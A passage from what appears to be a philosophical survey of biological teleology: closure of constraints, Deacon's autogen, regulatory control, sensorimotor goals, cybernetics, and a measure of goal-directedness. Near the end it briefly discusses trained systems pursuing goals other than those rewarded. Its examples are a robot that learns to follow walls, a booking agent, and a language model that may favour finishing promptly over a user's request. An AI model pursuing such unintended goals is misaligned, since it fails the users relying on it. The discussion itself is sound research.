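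Rider responds differently to the case of panic disorder, because the disorder belongs to a person. Rider suggests that what counts as dysfunction depends on the systems that regulate the body, and those systems are malfunctioning if they detect danger where there is none. Rider also cites Montévil and Mossio's rule that a subsystem of a larger closed system does not itself have closure. A cycle of panic attacks would then be like billiard balls bouncing forever on a frictionless table, because the balls keep each other moving but do not produce or repair each other.

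The rule would exclude the panic example, but taken literally it excludes too much. Mossio and Bich say that a multicellular organism and its cells both have closure. If belonging to a larger closed system ruled out closure, a liver cell could not have it.

### Closure as a model

Rider thinks it is a mistake to answer counterexamples one at a time, because extra conditions will only produce more marginal cases. In Rider's view, closure is better understood as a framework for building models than as a definition. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't maximize generality, realism and precision all at once, and closure is deliberately general. Rider compares it to the physicist Sadi Carnot's ideal engine, which was a way to understand work and efficiency in real engines rather than a design for building one.

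One of Rider's examples is a model by Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto of how breast tissue forms. It represents cells growing in a three-dimensional culture under five layers of constraint, including nutrients and mechanical forces. The cells can exert force on their neighbours, divide, move at random or die. They constrain each other directly, and indirectly by altering the material around them. Researchers can add or remove constraints to see what each contributes.

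If the framework helps people design experiments like this, it doesn't matter much that someone could also apply it to a gas leak. Rider admits that the account's main defenders have not clearly presented it this way, and says they want to describe the real causal structure of living things as well as guide research.

Rider's proposal supports the use of closure as a scientific tool, but not the inference from closure to purpose. A model of breast tissue can be useful whether or not the tissue has goals. If "this system has a goal" only meant that modelling the system as closed is useful, the organisational account would become a version of the view its defenders set out to improve on, namely that we are right to speak of goals whenever doing so helps an observer.

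### Ecosystems

Treating closure as a model makes it easier to say that a system has it to some degree. Montévil and Mossio speak of a "tendency to closure", and other researchers have extended this to ecosystems. Rider describes Nunes-Neto and colleagues' idealised model of the small community that lives in a bromeliad, a plant whose leaves can hold pools of water. The model traces the flow of energy to show how the producers and consumers depend on each other. El-Hani and colleagues think that organisms can have ecological functions in such a system even if it is not fully closed.

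Mossio and Bich tie goals to closure, not to being an organism, so they would accept that an ecosystem has a goal, just as a bacterium does, if someone showed that the ecosystem has closure. They would say the same of a climate system that includes living things, which they distinguish from the water cycle on its own.

This partly reverses Kant's verdict on grass and oxen. Suppose the oxen's dung feeds the grass and their grazing keeps out trees that would shade it. If the pasture as a whole had closure, feeding oxen would be one of the grass's functions. Whether the pasture would benefit is even more doubtful than in the bacterium's case, because a pasture can become woodland while most of its species survive elsewhere.

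### A ring of catalysts

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises the problem with an example from chemistry. Catalysts, such as enzymes, speed up reactions. If molecule A catalyses the production of B, B catalyses the production of C, and C catalyses the production of A, the three form an autocatalytic set, which makes more of itself as long as it has raw materials.

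García-Valdecasas argues that an autocatalytic set has the main features of autopoiesis, or self-making. Maturana and Varela excluded such sets because they do not produce their own boundary. García-Valdecasas considers this arbitrary, since Varela also held that a system is alive because of its pattern of processes, not its materials. He still thinks an autocatalytic set has no purpose, because it benefits nobody. The new molecules of A are not the old ones, and the "set" that grows is only an abstraction.

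He directs this argument at autopoiesis, but it seems to apply to closure of constraints as well. Each catalyst channels the production of the next and survives the reaction unaltered. Each depends on another, and the ring can't be split into two closed sets. Mossio and Bich seem prepared to accept this. In 2014 they knew of no clear lifeless examples outside theory and computer models. They expected any real one to be complex enough to border on biology and have an intrinsic goal, but a ring of three catalysts seems far simpler than that.

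García-Valdecasas objects instead that the organisational account never identifies who benefits from closure. He points out that hearts are necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulation, so something can be necessary for an effect without having that effect as its purpose. The organisational account can handle this example, because heart attacks do not help to maintain the body. It has more trouble with his general objection about who benefits, which is close to Bedau's.

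### Deacon's autogen

García-Valdecasas favours a stricter theory, which the anthropologist Terrence Deacon calls teleodynamics. It starts from the fact that dissipative structures use up whatever drives them. A hurricane evens out the differences in energy that power it, and a flame burns its own wax. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, call a process "terminal" if it runs by itself towards a state where change stops, as when sugar spreads through tea. A "targeted" process does work against such tendencies. They think only targeted processes have goals, so flames and hurricanes have none.

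Using up supplies can't be the whole difference, because bacteria in a sealed flask may also multiply until the sugar is gone. What matters for teleodynamics is whether the system limits the processes that would otherwise exhaust it. Deacon's autogen is an imaginary chemical system designed to show how this could happen without a cell or any genes. It works as follows:

1. Two catalysts produce each other from raw materials nearby. One of these reactions also yields a by-product.
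2. Molecules of the by-product tend to fit together into a closed shell, as the proteins in the coat of a virus do.
3. The shell grows fastest where the catalysts are most active, so it tends to close around some of them.
4. Catalysis stops inside the closed shell, and the autogen lies dormant.
5. Something breaks the shell. If there are raw materials outside, the catalysts start working again and produce more catalysts and more shell molecules.
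6. A new shell forms around them. If the pieces have scattered a little, more than one autogen may form.

Neither process would last on its own. The catalysts would use up their raw materials and drift apart, and the shell would stop growing once it had taken up the loose shell molecules. When the two are combined, catalysis keeps supplying shell molecules, while the shell keeps the catalysts together and halts their reactions before the raw materials run out. If the catalysts drift too far apart after the shell breaks, it can't re-form in time and the autogen is lost.

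While an autogen lies dormant, no catalysis takes place, and over many breaks new molecules replace the old ones. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that the link between the two processes persists, with each supplying the conditions the other needs. They call this link the "hologenic constraint", a constraint on how other constraints fit together. It survives dormancy and breakage as long as the right molecules stay near enough to rebuild the autogen. They regard it as both the autogen's target and what benefits from the repair.

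It isn't clear that this goes beyond closure. The catalysts depend on each other and on the shell that keeps them together, and the shell depends on the catalysts. A defender of the organisational account could describe all of that over one full cycle of breakage and repair, with dormancy as an inactive part of the cycle. García-Valdecasas expects the objection that the difference is only verbal, and replies that an autogen's processes hold each other back as well as support each other, which turns mere self-organisation into work for a beneficiary. This holding back is a real physical difference between an autogen and a ring of catalysts. But it does not show that lasting longer is good for the autogen, so the problem of the beneficiary remains.

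### Does an autogen represent an end?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon also claim that the hologenic constraint represents the state it helps to bring about. They use "represent" as biologists do when they say that a stretch of DNA represents a protein, without implying that an autogen has thoughts. Their reasons are that the autogen has its own persistence as a target, that it preserves its form of organisation while its molecules change, which they call memory, and that it responds differently when it is broken and when it is whole, which they call discrimination. A crystal also passes on its form as it grows, but they deny that it represents anything, because it does no work to counter damage.

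If a cell builds a faulty protein, the gene is still there as a standard that the protein fails to match. An autogen has no separate part that plays this role. If one rebuilds itself with slightly different catalysts and still works, García-Valdecasas and Deacon would count this as the kind of variation that lets autogens evolve rather than a mistake. That leaves falling apart for good as the main way an autogen can fail. Okasha's salmon, by contrast, can fail by heading for a stream that has dried up.

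Responding to damage is not enough either. Some plastics contain tiny capsules that burst when the plastic cracks, releasing resin that fills the gap, and few people would say that the plastic represents its uncracked state. An autogen also restores its ability to repair itself next time. That makes it a good model of a state that helps bring about its own return, but calling this a representation adds little.

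In 2024, García-Valdecasas and Deacon described the autogen as a molecular thought experiment, which Deacon had been developing since 2006. Nobody had made one by then. They call their description a proof of principle and say it is detailed enough to test. So far it shows that the idea is coherent. Somebody would still have to find catalysts whose by-product forms a shell, and show that the shell closes before the catalysts drift apart.

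### Where each view draws the line

The table gives each view's verdict on six cases. "Implied" marks a verdict that seems to follow from the view but that its defenders do not state in the works discussed here. Rider's proposal has no column because it is not meant to sort systems into those with goals and those without.

| Case | Toepfer | Mossio and colleagues | Mossio and Bich | García-Valdecasas and Deacon |
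|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No goal (implied) | No goal (implied) | No goal (implied) | No goal (implied) |
| Water cycle | Goal | Perhaps a goal, but no functions | No goal | No goal (implied) |
| Flame | Goal (implied) | Goal, but no functions | Undecided; at most a minimal goal, and no functions | No goal |
| Autogen, if someone made one | Goal (implied) | Goal and functions (implied) | Goal and functions, if it has closure (implied) | Goal |
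| Cell | Goal (implied) | Goal and functions | Goal and functions | Goal |
| Ecosystem | Goal (implied) | Goal if it maintains itself, and functions if it is also differentiated (implied) | Goal and functions, if it has closure | Goal only if it is an individual that benefits (implied) |

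## Where do goals other than survival come from?

If an organism's only intrinsic goal is its own maintenance, everything it does for a purpose must somehow serve that goal. This is easy to accept for some behaviour but much harder for the rest.

An owl hunts voles, and the food fuels its body and replaces worn-out parts. Two puppies chase each other round a garden. The game burns energy and risks injury, and although it may make them better hunters one day, they don't need it to survive this week. A Pacific salmon stops eating on its way back to the river where it hatched, swims upstream, spawns and dies. A worker honeybee stings an animal raiding the hive and dies because her barbed sting lodges in its skin and tears out of her body.

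A salmon that fails to clear a waterfall tries again, and its behaviour looks just as goal-directed as the owl's. This counts against one reply a defender of the organisational account could give, that the salmon and the bee are not pursuing goals.

### Bich's revision

In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) revises the account he and Mossio published ten years earlier. He finds that it covers too many systems and explains too little of what organisms do.

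The closure account covers too many systems, because ecosystems may also have closure and perhaps convection cells constrain themselves. People are more hesitant to say that a pond pursues goals than that an animal does. The account also explains too little, because it treats self-maintenance as all or nothing. It implies that an owl is achieving its goal as long as it is alive, whether it hunts, sleeps or moves to another wood. But biologists mostly want to explain why an organism does one of these things rather than another.

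Bich's remedy is regulatory control, which requires constraints that act on other constraints. An ordinary constraint, such as a pipe or a simple enzyme, channels a process whenever there is something to channel. When some condition inside or outside the system changes, a regulatory constraint alters what other constraints do in a way that helps maintain the system. One example is a kinase, an enzyme that can switch other enzymes on or off when a signal molecule is present.

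*E. coli*'s use of lactose, the sugar in milk, shows how this works. To live on lactose, the bacterium needs a transport protein that lets the sugar in and an enzyme that splits it.

1. When there is no lactose, a protein called the lac repressor sits on the DNA beside the genes for these two proteins. It stops the cell from copying the genes into messenger RNA, except occasionally, so the cell contains only a few molecules of each protein.
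2. Lactose arrives. A little gets in, and the enzyme turns some of it into a related sugar, allolactose.
3. Allolactose binds to the repressor and changes its shape, so that it comes off the DNA.
4. The cell still makes little of either protein while it has plenty of glucose, which it uses first. When glucose runs low, a signal molecule builds up and binds to another regulator, the catabolite activator protein. This attaches to the DNA and helps the copying machinery to start.
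5. The cell makes large amounts of both proteins and lives on lactose.
6. When the lactose runs out, so does the allolactose. The repressor returns to the DNA and production stops.

The transport protein and the enzyme are ordinary constraints. So is each gene, which serves as a template for messenger RNA and remains intact after the copying. The repressor is a regulatory constraint because it controls whether the genes can act as templates, in response to allolactose. The cell makes the repressor at much the same rate whether or not there is lactose, so changes in the repressor's activity, rather than its presence, switch the genes on and off. Cuciniello describes regulatory constraints as "metabolically decoupled", meaning that they work fairly independently of how the cell produces them.

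For Bich, closure gives the bacterium a goal, and regulation allows the bacterium to pursue it by making its parts act when needed and in a way that suits the circumstances. Regulation without closure would not be enough. A thermostat detects a change and responds to it, but it serves a purpose without having one of its own, a distinction Bich takes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. He therefore rejects González de Prado and Saborido's proposal that a regulatory part is purposive in its own right because it selects among possible states.

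The revised account also allows for mistakes. Laboratories often use a synthetic chemical called IPTG, which releases the repressor as allolactose does but cannot be digested by *E. coli*. The cell then uses material to make proteins that bring it no food. Under the basic account, nothing has gone wrong unless the cell dies, but under the revised account the cell has made a mistake, because it could have maintained itself better by keeping the genes switched off.

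Requiring regulation excludes flames and convection cells. Bich argues that they have at most one constraint, so no part could regulate another. It also excludes ecosystems unless someone shows that they regulate themselves, which he thinks remains possible. The toy cell with a membrane, an enzyme and a channel is a less clear case for him, because it has closure but no regulation. He calls basic closure teleological "in a minimal sense", yet he denies that an ecosystem with closure and no regulation is teleological, at least in the way that organisms are. The 2014 argument derived a goal from closure alone. If that argument was sound, the toy cell has a goal, and regulation only adds a way of pursuing it.

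### The salmon and the bee

Regulation explains the owl well. Its hunger, the time of night and the presence of prey all affect what it does next, and each option helps keep it alive. Bich adds that regulation sets "agendas" for the whole organism, periods in which one set of activities takes priority over others. His examples are feeding, rest, growth, reproduction and the phases of day and night. The puppies' chase could belong to growth, if play builds muscles and skills they will need.

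Reproduction is harder to fit into this account. Cells and animals regulate it, since a cell divides only at certain moments. But Bich counts a controlling constraint as regulatory only if it helps maintain the system. The hormones that prepare a salmon to spawn respond to its condition and alter the activity of many other constraints, but they also help kill it. By this definition, they control the salmon without regulating it, and the salmon does not spawn in order to maintain itself.

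One response is to enlarge the system being maintained. Cuciniello describes a dispute in which the philosopher Craig Delancey wanted separate accounts of functions within a lifetime and functions across generations, and Saborido and colleagues replied that self-maintenance can extend across generations. On their view, the salmon and its eggs belong to a longer-lived organisation that spawning maintains. DiFrisco and Mossio count two stages of such an organisation as continuous if an unbroken causal process links them and each has closure, even if they share no materials or functions.

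This gives spawning a goal, but it is no longer the salmon's own existence. The philosopher Tiago Rama, whose criticism Cuciniello also discusses, prefers to say that organisms have several central goals, including maintenance, development and reproduction, and that none of them reduces to another. That is closer to how biologists talk. But self-maintenance was supposed to explain why anything is a goal at all, so adding reproduction to the list requires another reason for counting it as a goal.

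One could argue similarly about the bee, with the colony as the larger system. Workers feed the queen and the young, and the queen lays the eggs that become workers. If the colony has closure, a worker's death could help to maintain the colony, much as a body maintains itself while losing skin cells. But Montévil and Mossio denied closure to their party of hunters and cooks because it divides into people who each have closure, and a hive likewise divides into bees that each have closure. A defender might relax that condition, which already raises a problem for bodies because they divide into cells. Even then, defending the hive would be the colony's intrinsic goal, not the bee's.

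In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) treats this kind of difficulty as a trade-off for the theory's main strength. The organisational account explains in physical terms what makes something purposive, but it can explain little about the variety of purposes that organisms have. Nahas starts from what he calls a way of life, which an organism pursues through many activities that fit together over its whole life cycle. Migrating and spawning clearly belong to a salmon's way of life, and play may well belong to a puppy's. Nahas acknowledges that the ecological approach he builds on has the opposite weakness. Because it assumes from the start that organisms are agents, it risks leaving unclear which systems it applies to.

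### Does regulation act on behalf of natural selection?

Cuciniello doubts that the revised version is still a naturalistic account, meaning one in which purposes belong to the causal order of nature and not just to how people describe it. The doubt is partly about changes like the caterpillar's, in which regulation alters the pattern of dependence that was supposed to make the organism cause and effect of itself.

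Bich and Derek Skillings hold that development is self-maintenance throughout. On their view, a tadpole's goal is to maintain its present organisation, not to become a frog. Cuciniello points out that the tadpole would then achieve its goal by dismantling the gills and tail it was supposed to maintain. The tadpole's organisation is continuous with the frog's, but that does not obviously make them a single self that both causes the change and results from it.

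Very young embryos are even harder for the theory to explain. The philosopher Laura Nuño de la Rosa argues that the dividing cells of an early vertebrate embryo do not yet form an integrated whole, so they cannot be maintaining one. Bich and Skillings reply that development begins when the cells come together as one organism, not with the egg, and that what happens before then is the reproduction of single cells. This reply is consistent, but it saves the theory by excluding the stage that looked like a counterexample.

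In the basic version of the organisational account, the circle of dependence fixes the goal. In the revised version, regulation selects among goals or ways of life, and regulatory constraints are partly independent of the circle they control. Cuciniello takes up Corti's question of what determines how such a system ought to work. Organisational theorists sometimes answer that regulatory systems evolved. But then the goals seem to come from natural selection, with regulation only implementing them, and it becomes unclear what is intrinsic about them.

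This objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Selection may explain why *E. coli* has a lac repressor, but biologists can find out what the repressor does for a living cell without knowing its history. Responding to IPTG is a mistake because it wastes material that the cell could use now. A salmon, by contrast, would presumably live longer if it stayed at sea and went on feeding, so its present self-maintenance gives it no reason to spawn. Anyone who says that a salmon is supposed to spawn will probably have to mention that its ancestors did.

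Cuciniello tentatively suggests treating intrinsic purpose as unfolding over evolutionary time. Organisms inherit their repertoire of regulated responses, but their activity also influences how their descendants evolve. The self-determining system might then be something like the lineage. This would fit the case of the salmon, whose spawning continues its lineage. It would also mean that an individual organism does not contain everything that gives it its goals.

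### Adaptivity

Ezequiel Di Paolo saw a similar gap in the theory of autopoiesis nearly twenty years before Bich's revision. He works in the enactive tradition, which holds that mind grows out of an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. In the theory of autopoiesis, a system either keeps producing itself or falls apart, which doesn't explain how things could go better or worse for it while it keeps producing itself.

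In *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005), Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. A system is adaptive if it can tell whether a change brings it closer to the limits of what it can survive or takes it further away, and can act on the difference before it reaches those limits. For example, a bacterium that makes protective proteins as the temperature rises, or swims somewhere cooler, is adaptive, while one that only withstands heat up to a certain temperature is robust.

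Adaptivity and regulatory control overlap considerably, and Bich cites Di Paolo's point that organisms have to keep changing in order to live. Di Paolo defines adaptivity by what a system must do, which is correct itself before it reaches a limit, while Bich describes the parts that do this, constraints that modify other constraints in response to conditions. *E. coli* fits both definitions because it starts making the proteins for lactose as its glucose runs low, before it starves. Neither idea helps explain the salmon, whose own activity takes it to the limit and then past it.

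### Habits that keep each other going

An animal may maintain more than its body. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for goals in the organisation of behaviour. Their basic unit is the sensorimotor scheme, a reliable way of coordinating perception and movement, such as walking down a road or grasping a cup. Schemes combine into strategies, such as taking the safest route to a shop, and strategies combine into activities, such as shopping or cooking.

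A habit sustains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that make the next one likely. Barandiaran and Rama think that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that only a web of interdependent habits makes up an identity that behaviour can help or harm. They compare this web to closure of constraints. Activity shapes the brain's wiring, which channels later activity, and people also arrange their rooms and make tools that support their habits.

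The body supports this web of habits, which in turn helps to feed the body, but the web has its own norms. This idea explains play better than anything in the revised biological account. A game of chase can sustain a puppy's ways of running, dodging and dealing with other dogs whether or not it ever helps the puppy find food. The idea also makes human self-sacrifice a little easier to understand. A hunger striker may act to preserve an identity as someone who keeps a commitment, even though this harms the body that supports it. But if the striker dies, the web of habits ends too, so its self-maintenance cannot fully explain the choice either.

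Barandiaran and Rama describe particular goals in terms of attractors, states that a system tends towards from a range of starting points, as the marble tends towards the bottom of the bowl. They recognise that not every attractor is a goal. If every attractor were a goal, wherever a system ended up would be its goal, so it could never fail, and every animal's final goal would be to die.

In their view, a goal is a temporary attractor that an agent's own organisation sets up and that disappears once the agent has satisfied it. They imagine a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, which the ball deforms as it moves. The agent is the organisation that shapes the sheet, not the ball. Goals are therefore another kind of second-order constraint, because they influence how schemes of movement combine. This view also allows for goals that nothing can satisfy. A bird, like Okasha's salmon, may keep heading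 for a breeding ground that climate change has ruined.

Goals form a branching order, with the maintenance of the whole web at the top and simple coordinated movements at the bottom. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. This goal requires both the drink and the glass, so getting each becomes a goal at the next level down. The drink can come from any one of several sources, such as the fridge, the pantry, a shop or a café, so if the fridge is empty, the person tries the pantry. If every source fails, the person gives up on ginger ale and tries another way of meeting the goal above it, perhaps by asking for iced tea. Real goals overlap and conflict too much to form a neat tree, and Barandiaran and Rama say they draw one for simplicity.

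Behaviour is teleological, on this proposal, if it depends on a goal from start to finish:

- **Initiation.** The goal shapes the action from early on. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note was not walking down the street in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
- **Execution.** The agent makes up for disturbances and can switch strategy if something blocks the way.
- **Termination.** Success leads on to something else. After failure, the agent adjusts the action, tries another or gives up in favour of a related goal. Blind repetition, like that of a faulty washing machine stuck in one programme, counts against goal-directedness.

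The agent need not do all of this on every occasion, but it must be disposed to. Nagel's plasticity and persistence roughly correspond to the requirement on execution. The marble loosely meets that requirement, but reaching the bottom or failing to has no further consequences for it.

In this framework, an error is a breakdown of coordination. For example, opening a hand to grip a fridge door depends on the arm having reached the door. If the arm has stopped short, the two movements no longer fit together, and this may also disrupt the larger goal of getting something from the fridge.

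### The infant who looks in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their proposal on a mistake Piaget discovered in infants between about eight and twelve months old. An experimenter hides a toy at place A while the infant watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three repetitions, the experimenter hides the toy at place B, again in full view. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A.

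Several findings suggest that infants do not simply forget that the toy still exists. More trials at A make the error more likely. Older infants make it only after a longer delay, roughly five seconds at ten months compared with three at eight. Infants who stand up for the B trial do better than those who stay seated. When infants only have to look, they make no robust error. If someone moves the infant to the other side of the table after the A trials, B is now where A used to be from the infant's viewpoint, and the infant succeeds by reaching to the same side as before.

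Following the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between two attractors. Memory of the movement, built up over the earlier trials, draws the infant towards A, while short-term memory of where the toy went draws it towards B. The infant may look towards B while moving to A.

They check the case against their requirements. Infants redirect their reach if someone moves the target, which meets the requirement to compensate for disturbances. They found no study of whether infants in this task switch strategy when something blocks the way, so they rely on research into infants who face steep slopes and stairs. After a failed search, infants look more at the adults around them, which suggests that the infants expected to find the toy. Infants often repeat the error over five to seven trials before correcting it. Some apparently turn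 straight from A to B after finding nothing, but the evidence for this comes from private communication with experimenters. This is a significant gap because the proposal depends heavily on what happens after failure.

A deeper difficulty is that loss of coordination does not show which movement was wrong. If looking and reaching disagree, the looking could equally be at fault. The reach is wrong because the infant wants the toy, not because the two movements fail to match. Barandiaran and Rama would appeal to the branching order, in which getting the toy serves higher goals and ultimately the maintenance of the infant's web of habits. But one wrong reach hardly threatens that web, and they even cite Clearfield and colleagues' argument that such errors are a necessary and beneficial step towards flexible behaviour. Judged by what maintains and develops the infant's sensorimotor organisation,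 the mistake might therefore be good. The case supports their description of goal-directed behaviour much better than it supports their view of where its norms come from.

They also suggest that behaviour organised by nested goals should show pink noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones in a regular proportion. Pink noise also appears in electronic components, so finding it could not establish that a system has goals.

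### From autonomy to agency

A further question is whether a system that maintains itself is thereby an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that closure is the ground of agency but does not amount to it. They separate four conditions that other writers often run together:

| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints that make it up, while matter and energy flow through it |
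| Goal-directedness | Tends to preserve or reach an organisation in which it can survive |
| Agency | Uses its own organisation to adjust its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen |
| Open-endedness | Rebuilds the means by which it senses and acts, and the norms that define its future survival |

They present these conditions as only partially ordered, with exceptions, rather than as successive stages of evolution. A virus, for instance, is not autonomous because it does not regenerate all its own constraints, but inside a host it can take part in processes that resemble those of an agent.

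López-Díaz and Gershenson mainly add time, which Rosen's diagrams leave out. They start from Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's later version of those diagrams, which distinguishes making components from assembling them, and give each process a characteristic delay. They argue that real closure has to be spread over time, because other processes must renew each constraint before it fails. What happens now therefore affects whether the system will be viable later, and they see in this a primitive form of anticipation that doesn't require a separate predictor.

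This makes the step from autonomy to agency smaller than it first appears. If closure in physical systems is always spread over time, and this already brings some anticipation, then every physical system with closure seems to be at least a rudimentary agent. To avoid this conclusion, López-Díaz and Gershenson need the further requirement that the anticipation selectively changes how the system deals with its environment. A bacterium would clearly meet this requirement if, on encountering one sugar, it began to make proteins for a second sugar that usually follows. The toy cell would not, because it renews its membrane at a steady rate whatever happens outside.

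Anticipation lets an agent do more about its future, but it does not by itself supply goals beyond survival, because the futures that matter here are still those in which its organisation lasts. Open-endedness comes closer to supplying such goals, since it would let a system change the norms that determine whether its future counts as viable.

### Metabolism or a self-sustaining pattern

The versions differ over what has to maintain itself. Bich's revised account ties an organism's goals to metabolism, broadly understood as producing and repairing its parts from matter and energy, and to the regulation of that work. Di Paolo's original account of adaptivity also builds on a system that produces itself, and adaptivity's limits are those of the system's survival. The basic account of closure and the theory in *A Matter of Time* do not require the chemistry of living cells. López-Díaz and Gershenson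 call closure substrate-neutral and allow that a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent, but it would still have to renew the physical constraints it depends on.

Only Barandiaran and Rama let goals depend on a self-sustaining pattern of activity without requiring that pattern to build the body that carries it out. In animals, the pattern still depends on a metabolism, but Barandiaran and Rama's argument for separate sensorimotor norms does not establish that it must depend on one.

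## How does this differ from optimising a target?

A salmon that dies in order to spawn is a problem for the organisational account, because spawning does not keep the salmon in existence. The problem does not arise if goals are optimisation targets. An optimisation target is a quantity or state that a system brings about as fully as it can. A system can have a target because someone built or trained it to pursue one, or because an observer finds it useful to interpret the system that way. An observer who takes the salmon's target to be its number of surviving offspring can predict that it will swim upstream, leap repeatedly at a waterfall and die, without asking what maintains its body.

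Most work on AI uses this idea of a goal. It began with devices that hold a single variable steady.

### Set points

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed studying any object by its output and how that output relates to its input, leaving out its inner structure. By output they meant any change the object makes in its surroundings, and by input any outside event that alters the object. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it.

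A controller in this tradition holds some variable at a set point, such as the thermostat's 20 degrees. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early discussion of cybernetics, describes control in both organisms and machines as a question of "signals in closed paths". It treats energy as irrelevant because what travels round the circuit is information. The set point can move, as when a fever raises the temperature the body maintains.

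Mossio and Bich see this generality as the main strength of cybernetics, but also as its decisive weakness, because it hides the difference between a thermostat and an animal. Their objection is a good reason to think that cybernetics leaves out something important about organisms, but not that it predicts badly. An engineer predicting what a controller will do next needs to know the set point, the sensor and the delays in the circuit, but seldom who chose the set point or built the sensor.

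### Utility and reward

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better by some standard. A set point is a special case of this. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at temperature T, the utility could be U = −(T − 20)², which is 0 at 20 degrees, −1 at 19 and −4 at 18.

Unlike a bare set point, a utility function can express trade-offs. Suppose heating uses g units of gas and each unit lowers utility by c, so that U = −(T − 20)² − c·g. A controller maximising U would let the room settle a little below 20 degrees when gas became expensive. A utility function can also handle risk through expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Ignoring gas, an even chance of 18 or 20 degrees has an expected utility of −2, worse than the −1 of a certain 19 degrees.

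In reinforcement learning, the target is the sum of the rewards given at each step. A developer might give a cleaning robot 1 point for each gram of dust it picks up and take away 50 points if it falls down the stairs.

The optimisation account has considerable advantages. It applies to any system, regardless of its material or origin. It also allows for degrees of success and lets an observer test a proposed goal by checking whether the system behaves as predicted. The organisational account has no comparable way to calculate what a bacterium will do when food lies in one direction and safety in another.

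### What training rewards and what the system pursues

Like the booking agent, a trained robot may pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Suppose the developer trains the cleaning robot in simulated flats where dust collects along the walls. The robot earns its reward by picking up dust, but it might learn to follow walls even where there is no dust. In the training flats, "collect dust" and "follow walls" predict the same movements, so the developer would need a flat with dust in the middle of the floor to see which goal the robot has learned.

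A language model complicates this further because it also receives a goal in its instructions. Developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may also train them to keep their answers short and finish promptly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) points out that such training could conflict with a user's request for great precision. A model that stops early may be pursuing the user's goal half-heartedly or pursuing promptness quite well, and its behaviour on that one task would look the same in either case.

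### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The optimisation view risks becoming trivial, because any behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal. A stone that lies still, for example, fully achieves the goal of lying still. The philosopher Daniel Dennett answers that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

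Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse, which can tell where it is, moves one way or the other. To find out how far the mouse is directed at cheese, an observer does the following:

1. Choose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how a mouse with that utility would behave at every level of competence. At each level, assume that its moves are otherwise as random as possible. Entropy measures this randomness.
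3. Find the level that best predicts the real mouse.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every move as equally likely.

For a single decision, the second step gives the probability of a move d in a situation s as

p(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all the available moves d′. The number β represents competence. When β is 0 all moves are equally likely, and as β grows the best move becomes almost certain. With n available moves, the score is

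MEG = max over β of E[log p(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where E is the average over what the system really does. If there are several decisions, the observer adds up the terms for each.

If a mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, which happens when β = log 2. The average log-probability of this prediction, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting a probability of 0.5 for each move gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

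These scores measure evidence. If a mouse goes to the cheese in eight trials out of ten, the cheese hypothesis with β = log 2 makes that record about seven times as probable as coin-tossing does. If it goes there in all ten, the hypothesis that it always seeks cheese makes the record 1,024 times as probable as coin-tossing does.

MEG has several sensible properties. It stays the same if you double every utility or add the same constant to them all. It is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. It also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because consistently avoiding the cheese isn't accidental either. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

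They also tried the measure on a small simulated world in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best possible agent's score also fell, because more ways of behaving now succeeded. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always made for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the four-square goal did.

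However, MEG does not solve the problem of the marble in the bowl. Suppose an observer treats the marble's direction of roll as a choice between left and right, and reaching the bottom as the target. The marble rolls towards the bottom every time, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A follower of Dennett would reasonably reply that gravity predicts the marble just as well, so the goal adds nothing. But MEG compares the goal only with random guessing, not with a physical explanation. Earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others, which MacDermott and colleagues discuss, comes closer to making this comparison by estimating the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device".

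The result also depends on which variables the observer picks. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions and the observer may use any utility function, so MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's directedness towards the text it produces. The wrong variables can also hide a goal. An observer who never measures cheese won't discover that the mouse is after it.

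### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A mouse might find the cheese only 80 per cent of the time because it has a poor sense of smell, and MEG would not distinguish this from a lack of interest. Everitt and colleagues try to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

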